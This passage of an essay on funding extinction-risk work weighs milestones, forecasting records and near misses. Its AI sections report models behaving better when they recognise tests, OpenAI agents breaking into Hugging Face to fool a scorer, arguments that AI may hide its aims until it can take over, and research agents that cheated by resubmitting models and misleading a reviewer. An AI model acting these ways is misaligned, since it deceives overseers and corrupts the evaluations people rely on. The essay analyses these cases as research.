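A high correlation with capabilities suggests that companies will improve truthfulness anyway as their models get better. Truthfulness may still be important, but a grant for it adds less. Random scores would have a low correlation, so a low correlation alone doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The models in the study are long out of date, and the figures may be different for current ones. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capabilities, which a funder could make a condition of a grant.

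### When a model recognises the test

A benchmark unrelated to ability can still mislead if models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models often wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test. Models that noticed this were less likely to act covertly against their instructions, and the researchers' experiments indicated that noticing was part of the reason. METR (2026) warned in March that the same problem may have weakened the alignment tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

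For example, two hypothetical models might misbehave in 1% of cases when they recognise that they are being tested and in 10% when they don't. The older model recognises 20% of tests, so it misbehaves in 8.2% of tests (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%). The newer model recognises 90%, so it misbehaves in only 1.9%. Misbehaviour in tests would fall by more than three-quarters, but both models would still misbehave 10% of the time in real use.

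More capable models will probably be better at spotting tests, so this error could grow as the stakes rise. It is also hard to correct. Testers can count the times a model writes that it suspects a test, but it might suspect one without mentioning it.

### A low rating that METR only partly trusts

Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines such tests into one judgement of the risk that models with aims their developers didn't intend cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argues, among other things, that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone noticing, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor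 chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and used only the internal version of Anthropic's report.

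If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the next model could raise it even if every alignment score stays the same. A funder of alignment training research then couldn't treat the "low" rating as a sign that the research had worked.

Their doubt about detection matters even more. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the risk is low, and the methods produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when it is. If they also produce that rating 70% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" rating should raise the reader's confidence to only 84%. If they do so just 10% of the time, it should raise it to 97%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether 70% or 10% is closer to the truth, because nobody has tried the methods on a model known to pose a high risk of catastrophe.

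A different problem is that people who agree on a milestone in advance can still disagree about when it has been reached. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July.

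### How MacArthur left the nuclear field

The MacArthur Foundation, which had helped pay for the work behind the law to dismantle Soviet weapons, later tried a milestone strategy and withdrew from the field when the milestones became unattainable. From 2015, its "Big Bet" on nuclear risk aimed to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used in nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. The foundation wanted the system of nuclear treaties and norms to be more stable by 2025, and countries to have committed to a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030. By June 2020, it had made 228 grants worth a total of $100.8 million to 88 organisations.

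MacArthur hired the evaluation firm ORS Impact to examine the strategy's theory of change. The firm's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) reached a different conclusion about each part of the theory.

| Part of the chain | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|
| From grants to early results | Good evidence. Grantees produced credible policy ideas, kept diplomats talking and contributed to some national decisions |
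| From early results to a stable system by 2025 | Weak evidence. The system was "considerably weaker" than when the strategy began |
| From a stable system to an agreement by 2030 | No sign of progress, and talks on one proposed treaty had stalled |

Among their successes, the grantees helped develop solutions for Japan's surplus plutonium and contributed to the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina. Meanwhile, the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and two other agreements. The evaluators concluded that there was "not a clear line of sight" to the later goals in the time available. They suggested that the reason might be a hostile political climate, data too poor to reveal the grants' effects, or gaps in the theory of change.

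Those explanations call for different responses. A hostile climate might be a reason to wait, poor data a reason to measure better and a faulty theory a reason to change the strategy. MacArthur chose to stop funding nuclear security. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that every Big Bet had a time limit and a review halfway through, and that managing director Valerie Chang said the decision was based on this information. MacArthur Foundation's *A year of critical work and tough calls* dates the decision to the end of 2020 and says the foundation set aside another $30 million for a closing programme. By then the foundation also had a new president and its lead nuclear grantmaker had left, so the missed milestones may not fully explain the decision.

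The exit drew criticism. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated the funding gap after 2023 at about $5 million a year, even counting new donors, and called the field highly neglected. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy (*After More Than $1 Billion in Funding*) that the field faced more acute problems than the others MacArthur was leaving, partly because it had so few funders. The MacArthur Foundation published an evaluation of the closing programme, which acknowledged that the foundation had left "at a sensitive moment", when global risks were heightened.

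The MacArthur Foundation had good grounds for giving up on its 2025 and 2030 goals, but the evaluation is much weaker support for leaving the nuclear field. The foundation warned that the evaluators had not assessed nuclear work in general and that applying their findings more broadly would be a misuse. The evaluators had also listed remaining opportunities, such as supporting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

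The missed milestones also don't show that the grants failed to reduce risk. If the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe rose from 1% to 1.4% but would have risen to 1.5% without the grants, then the grants lowered it by 0.1 percentage points, even though a funder watching the treaties would have seen only decline. The evaluators described much of the progress as "palliative", meaning that it slowed the decline without reversing it, but they found it hard to link the grants to the number of nuclear weapons or the number of countries that have them. The grants may have slowed the decline or made no difference to it.

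### What makes a milestone more trustworthy

Funders should first look for evidence on whether reaching a milestone leads to the next step toward lower risk. MacArthur knew that its grantees could produce ideas and meetings, but had much less reason to think these would stabilise the treaty system. In AI, researchers can test some of these links directly, for example by training copies of a model with and without a new safety method and comparing how often each misbehaves in ordinary use. If the method improves test scores but doesn't reduce misbehaviour in ordinary use, a funder should stop treating higher scores as progress.

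Several measures are better than one if they can fail for different reasons. Three written tests are little better than one if the model recognises all three as tests. Combining a written test with records of real use and an examination of the model's internal workings would be more useful. At least one measure should look for harm that the intervention causes in ways the others would miss, as the count of deaths did in CAST. For example, a funder of safety testing could check whether companies release riskier models sooner once their scores improve.

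A milestone should also be hard to reach without doing the work it is meant to measure. Grantees and AI models can both aim for easy points. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scorer. One remedy is to compare a grantee's model with equally capable models trained without the grantee's method. If the grantee's model rises from 60 to 80 on a safety test in a year, but the comparison models score 76, a funder should credit the method with 4 points, not 20.

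Outsiders can make gaming even harder by choosing some of the tests after the grantee has finished. They also need to be free to publish a bad result. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, though it let METR publish it in full.

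## Can expert and forecaster judgement be checked?

Someone has to judge whether a milestone matters, and that person can be wrong too. Nobody can score an opinion about extinction, but researchers have checked many of the predictions that forecasters make about prices and test results, and that grantmakers make about what their grantees will do. A funder would like to know whether people who predict these things accurately should also be trusted on extinction.

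### The tournament's first answers

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made short- and long-range forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

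Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

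The participants made some of their largest errors on AI and climate technology.

| What happened | Superforecasters' forecast | Experts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% likely | 8.6% likely |
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% likely | 21.4% likely |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% likely | 25% likely |
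| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% likely | 43.5% likely |
| Hydrogen made with renewable power cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Machines took 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

If the four AI results were independent, together they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 65. But faster progress in language models could explain all four, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence. The superforecasters were more accurate on both climate questions because they had expected less change. They seem to have been just as cautious about AI, which made their forecasts less accurate there.

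Other records also show forecasters underestimating AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored forecasts against the latest 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were again among those who underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

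This is a reason to distrust superforecasters about the speed of AI progress, but someone who misjudges that may still be right about the danger. The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their beliefs about long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. A funder therefore can't use these scores to choose between a forecaster who thinks extinction is likely and one who thinks it is very unlikely.

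Older forecasts don't help much. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found that they were often too vague to score. The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030.

AI systems could at least make forecasts much cheaper. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which AI models estimate the probability of catastrophes, though nobody can score AI models on extinction either. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) points out that researchers still need to learn how well AI forecasters' success carries over to less ordinary questions, including the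 conditional ones that funders need.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were specialists worried about AI. The two groups read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

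The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would narrow the gap between the median pair by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

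One reason is that evidence can move both groups in the same direction. Suppose finding such abilities raised the sceptics' forecast from 0.12% to 0.5% and the worried group's from 20% to 25%. Both groups would have learned something, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to 24.5. If testers found nothing and the forecasts fell to 0.1% and 15%, the gap would shrink to about 15 points, which is still far too wide for the groups to agree on how much to spend.

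Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI: 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. No question that resolves by 2030 tests either starting point directly.

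The tournament found no sign that good forecasting records predict good judgement about extinction. Without evidence of that link, it isn't fair to infer, as one reader of the institute's summary did, that a long argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with good records. The study's groups also weren't random samples, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped to find the worried participants.

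### How well grantmakers predict their own grants

Open Philanthropy also scored predictions that its own staff could attach to grant proposals, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the United Kingdom by a certain date. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) analysed the 743 that staff had marked true or false.

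Staff were mostly well calibrated, except on predictions above 90%. There were just eight of these, and only slightly more than half came true. The average Brier score was 0.217, where zero is perfect and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

This score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + p(1 − p) − resolution

Here p is the share of events that happened, which was about half, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Open Philanthropy's was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which leaves a calibration error of only about 0.004. Its staff were about as confident as they should have been, but not very good at telling in advance which predictions would come true. Prieto suggests they would need to spend longer on each forecast to do better, since they made most of them in seconds or minutes.

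GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) compares 198 staff forecasts with their results. Staff were slightly too optimistic about events they thought likely and slightly too pessimistic about those they thought unlikely. Grantees also finished later than staff expected.

Open Philanthropy's figures may overstate its staff's accuracy, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. The predictions were also about milestones, and some were only about opinions. One gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, and another gave a 75% chance that an expert it trusted would think the work "very good". A grantmaker could get predictions like these right every time and still fund work that does nothing to reduce extinction risk.

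An outsider can judge the grants instead. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched the web for what had become of 23 grants worth about $800,000. The fund had made them at least two years earlier.

| Sempere's rating | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
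| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

He left out another five grants because of a perceived conflict of interest. Of the 28 grants including those five, he rated 11 at least as successful as expected and left 11 unrated. The true success rate by his standard could therefore be anywhere from 39% to 79%. Some grantees he first suspected of producing nothing turned out to have unpublished or hard-to-find work.

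The ratings also don't measure effects on extinction risk. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, but added that its value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or wider social change, which is hard to measure. His most useful finding for a funder is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than others.

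### Can reviewers pick the best research?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has much more data. Panels of scientists score its grant applications, and researchers can count the papers and citations that follow. In an analysis of more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, those with better scores tended to have better results, even among applicants with similar track records. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations.

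Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants that panels had ranked in the top 20%, because the NIH now seldom funds anything lower. Within that group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If you picked one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score only 54% of the time.

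Both findings can be true. Among the top 20%, a score ten points better was associated with about 96 more citations, so the panels' scores had some predictive value. But a single grant's citation count typically differed from the prediction by about 600. The small advantage adds up over thousands of grants, but a funder choosing between two good applications would do almost as well by picking at random.

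Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick out the best fifth of applications and then choose among them by lottery. A lottery would create a group of similar applicants who didn't get the money, which extinction funders badly need for comparison. Neither analysis could show whether panels had rejected excellent projects, because both covered only funded grants.

Citations are only a proxy, and panels that struggle to predict citations haven't shown that they can predict something harder, such as whether a paper improves safety.

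### When safety researchers agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals that an AI model had written. At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another researcher agreed only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings, but overall agreement didn't improve. However, when a researcher felt strongly confident after a discussion, researchers outside that discussion agreed with them 68% of the time.

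To build a benchmark for testing whether AI models can judge safety research, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that a human expert would match the label 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals.

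The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, but 48% when it did less reasoning. The other models did about as well as chance. Even at its best, Fable 5 made some mistakes by giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Baig and colleagues had asked the researchers not to focus on this.

These scores measure agreement, because nobody knows which proposals would have reduced the risk. Suppose two researchers judge independently and each picks the better proposal with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

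Agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two researchers make independent yes/no judgements and are equally accurate, 77% agreement is consistent with each being right either 87% or 13% of the time. If they share a mistaken assumption, they could agree every time and always be wrong. A model's disagreement with the researchers' labels may reflect poor judgement or something the researchers missed, and we can't tell which from the labels.

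The low initial agreement is still useful evidence, because two people who contradict each other can't both be right. But it may be due more to the conditions than to the researchers, since a commenter on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal. Grantmakers usually spend longer, but they could test themselves the same way by scoring applications separately before they talk.

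Researchers can get much closer to measuring accuracy when an experiment gives an answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development and let them design a series of experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the expert standard with less than half the compute. So at least one model has good judgement about which experiment to run next, once someone else has chosen the problem and the results can be scored. Funders of safety research have to choose the problem themselves, without such a score to check their judgement.

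### Whether to use the numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing sufficiently like extinction from AI has happened. They can calculate it from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no one has such a theory of how technology and governments will develop. Or they can offer a personal judgement and point to their record. In the tournament, these judgements varied widely. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster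 put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said almost zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record wouldn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, except that G never gives a probability below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from zero to one, G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. The difference in their average scores is so small that chance obscures it. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of F scoring better under the Brier score, and about a hundred million under a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

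Those numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so one may get luckier questions. If both forecast the same events, researchers using the logarithmic score need only about 100,000 questions, or roughly 1,000 if every event has a true chance below 1%. They could collect that many, especially with AI forecasters, and so detect whether a forecaster exaggerates the chances of ordinary rare events. But a forecaster who is accurate about rare floods or coups may be wrong about AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nothing similar has happened still applies.

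They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to work on its risks or take up forecasting. Reciprocal scoring wouldn't remove a bias that all the forecasters share, and forecasters may now anchor on the tournament's published medians. The forecasters have underestimated AI progress, which is some evidence that their risk estimates are too low, though progress concerns what AI can do rather than whether it will kill everyone.

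Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine, and that a guess doesn't qualify. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, which would include most of the funders who work on extinction risk. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high, and that Narayanan and Kapoor are too uncertain to be confident in their belief that restricting AI would make things worse.

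Another reply is that funders who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose a $10 million programme would remove a thousandth of whatever extinction risk AI poses. The same money would save about 4,650 lives if it were spent on paying parents to have their children vaccinated, at about $2,150 per death averted. A thousandth of eight billion lives is eight million, so the AI programme would save more lives in expectation if the risk is above 4,650 in eight million, or about 0.06%. A funder who believes the programme would work that well, wants to save as many living people as possible and still chooses the vaccines is acting as if the risk were below 0.06%.

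This reply doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that an implicit estimate is still a guess. But a funder can use the break-even figure to check whether the disagreement affects its choice. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the risk well above 0.06%, so the funder would choose the AI programme on either estimate. If the programme would remove only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the break-even figure rises to about 0.6%, which lies between the two medians. The funder would then have to decide which group to believe, and neither group's record on the 38 questions would help.

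## Do small failures resemble the large one?

Funders who doubt forecasts of extinction can look instead at failures that have already happened. This works for nuclear power because a broken generator is one of the failures that can lead to core damage, so a plant that fixes its generators is less likely to have a meltdown. Fixing today's AI failures lowers the risk of extinction only if they share causes with the failure that would lead to extinction, and several writers on AI doubt that they do.

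### Why the worst failure might come without warning

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that if this works for AI, people will probably survive, because they will notice the problems and fix them. He concludes that AI is most likely to kill everyone in futures where trial and error fails, and he wants safety work to concentrate on those futures.

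Suppose there is an 80% chance that trial and error works for AI, with a 2% risk of extinction if it does and a 50% risk if it doesn't. The total risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50%, or 11.6%. Fixing every visible failure would remove only 1.6 of those percentage points, because the other 10 come from futures where trial and error doesn't work. But researchers make most of their progress through trial and error. A funder should still spend a dollar on the futures where people can learn from failures if it would remove more than about six times as large a share of the risk there as it would in the other futures.

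Trial and error could break down because an AI's abilities jump suddenly, or because it behaves well to deceive people. Wentworth thinks simpler causes deserve attention too. He imagines a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing error messages. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so it fails silently. Wentworth thinks training AI on people's ratings of its answers will also hide faults, though it will fix some of them.

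For example, a model might have 100 faults, of which reviewers can see 80. Training removes 40 of the visible faults and teaches the model to conceal another 30. Reviewers now see only 10 faults, but 60 remain, and the number they can't see has risen from 20 to 50.

People may also not know what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm appeared only after decades of use on a huge scale. Wentworth also imagines someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator passes every test, but the person never thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb.

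In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide AI development into a period before AI can kill everyone and a period after, when it would succeed if it tried. Researchers can safely test their methods only in the first period, but those methods have to keep AI from ever trying in the second.

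Testing an AI before it can seize power has been compared to testing whether a colleague would make a safe dictator by giving him mock powers over a town. He knows that the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so his good behaviour is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI that wants power but can't yet seize it has a similar reason to behave.

Researchers could trick a weak AI into thinking it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI weak enough to fall for this differs from one that can find a real opportunity. They add that a theory can pass many tests and still fail in new conditions. Newton's physics predicted almost everything people could observe, but it would fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

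These arguments show that the two periods differ, but not that methods from the first will fail in the second. One commenter in the debate over the book pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, despite the differences between the two places.

### The case for expecting warnings

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher's essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that AI abilities have so far grown continuously. AI passes human level in different skills at different times, and companies give each generation of models longer and more independent work. Successive models might do an intern's job, then a manager's, and perhaps eventually run a town.

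The essay argues that models could become treacherous without warning only if every generation hid it perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. It calls this very unlikely and predicts failures of increasing size long before one that kills everyone. People could still explain those failures away, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

Commenters on *A non-review* raised a good objection. Suppose AI above a certain level of ability can reliably hide its aims, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only deceptive AIs that hide their aims badly, but their methods would have to work on ones that hide them well. This problem would remain even if AI ability grew smoothly. It also doesn't require every AI to fool people from the start, because early failures might teach developers to fix only what they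 can detect.

The essay's author answers that researchers learn from each generation of AI and apply the lessons to the next, which is only slightly different, so they never have to generalize directly from today's failures to the final one. This is persuasive for most of these steps, but one of them takes AI from being unable to take over to being able to, and nobody can repeat that step if it goes wrong. According to *Lawfare*'s review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open, one of which is what happens before the first superhuman AI.

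The Hugging Face break-in was a visible failure of the kind the essay predicts, but it also showed that a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, explores whether developers could use careful trial and error to turn an AI that mostly accepts correction into one that always does. It still calls an attempt to build such a superintelligence reckless and likely to fail.

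Developers could gather evidence on this dispute by recording how well each fix works on the next generation of models before they adjust the fix. If fixes usually carry over, small failures are a good guide to slightly larger ones. If fixes often stop working, developers will have reason to doubt the gradual view well before the dangerous step.

### Fixing failures that researchers can measure

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model by training it to pursue a hidden aim. They then ask people who don't know the aim to find it. Because the researchers know the aim, they can count what the search misses, which they can't do with an ordinary model whose aims nobody knows.

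If the searchers find ten out of ten planted flaws, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). More trials would narrow the range, but only for flaws like the planted ones. Flaws that arise by themselves may be harder to find, and testers can't plant kinds of flaws they haven't imagined.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten failures that models already had, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak". Teams of five AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train each failure out of a small open model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its score. A team could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

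For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if a method makes no progress on one benchmark, so agents couldn't succeed by improving only the easy ones. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

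The agents made progress on all ten failures. How far their methods would help with other failures and other models is a separate matter.

| Does the improvement carry over to | What Chen and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| A benchmark the agents never saw? | Yes, for all ten failures |
| Conversations in which another AI probes for bad behaviour? | Yes, for almost every failure and length of conversation |
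| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large? | Yes, when they applied the same method to the larger model |
| A model that then gets extensive further training on other tasks? | They didn't test this |
| A failure that has no benchmark? | They have no evidence, and the agents would have no score to improve |

When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over well, which is another reason for funders to rely on several measures. But the increase in model size is modest. The original models had between two and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the most advanced models are far more capable than any of them.

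Chen and colleagues tried one experiment closer to the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the Opus model's alignment score to 65% with about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than companies normally use. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. But the score covers only the ten chosen failures, and neither model was known to be hiding an aim.

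The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures for which the researchers proposed methods. The comparison was unequal, because each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people choose what to measure and agents search for ways to improve it. If this works, failures with good benchmarks will become cheap to fix, and funders should put more of their money into finding failures that don't have good benchmarks.

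Monitoring caught the agents themselves cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by luck. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitor might miss cheating by agents that were.

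Another proposal is to train an AI to predict which failures will appear in the next generation of models from what developers know about the current one. The training data would come from past generations, where the failures that followed are already known. The forecaster would quantify how closely failures in one generation resemble those in the next, which people now judge mostly by intuition.

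### Near misses that make people bolder

People can draw the wrong lesson even from a small failure that shares causes with a catastrophe. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't.

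Dillon and Tinsley later worked with Matthew Cronin on hurricanes. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes the first of two experiments, in which about 100 people imagined they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance. One group heard nothing about past near misses, another heard of one the previous year, and a third heard of one in each of the past three seasons.

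According to Newswise's *Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, people who had experienced near misses chose less insurance, and some chose none. In a second experiment, they were less willing to evacuate. Experts in risk and natural disasters made the same choices as the public.

It is sometimes reasonable to relax after a lucky escape. Suppose the chance of a storm reaching the area in a given year is either 10% or 30%, and the chance that a storm floods the house is either 20% or 60%. If the owner initially considers the two values for each chance equally likely, the estimated yearly risk of a flood is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%.

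| What happened | New yearly risk of a flood |
|---|---|
| No storm for one year | 7.5% |
| One storm, which missed the house | 8.3% |
| Storms three years running, all of which missed | 7.2% |

The house stays dry in both the quiet year and the year with a single near miss, but the near miss should make the owner slightly more worried because it shows that storms do come. After three near misses, the evidence that the house is well placed outweighs the evidence that storms come. An owner who already knew the odds would have no reason to change their mind in any of these cases.

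In Dillon and Tinsley's 2008 experiments, participants had information suggesting a high risk, so luck should have reassured them very little. The results suggest that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering the probability they would have given for a disaster. Their later paper, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), found that a harmless near miss didn't change people's general appetite for risk but made them more optimistic in general, which helped explain why they took fewer precautions.

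How people respond to a near miss depends heavily on how it is described. In *Close encounters*, Dillon contrasts describing an event as a disaster that was avoided with describing it as one that almost happened. People who hear how close the harm came take more precautions than people who hear only that all was well. A company that stresses that nobody was hurt when it reports an AI incident may therefore make its readers less careful, even if the report is accurate.

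Behaviour outside these experiments is more mixed. Dillon cites a study of South Carolina residents who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but the storm struck North Carolina instead. The wasted trip played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached soon afterwards. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews research in which some farmers became more careful after a near miss while others took more risks.

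Managers can influence whether an organisation recognises a near miss or counts it as a success. Design World reports on a study of anomalies during unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that NASA was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

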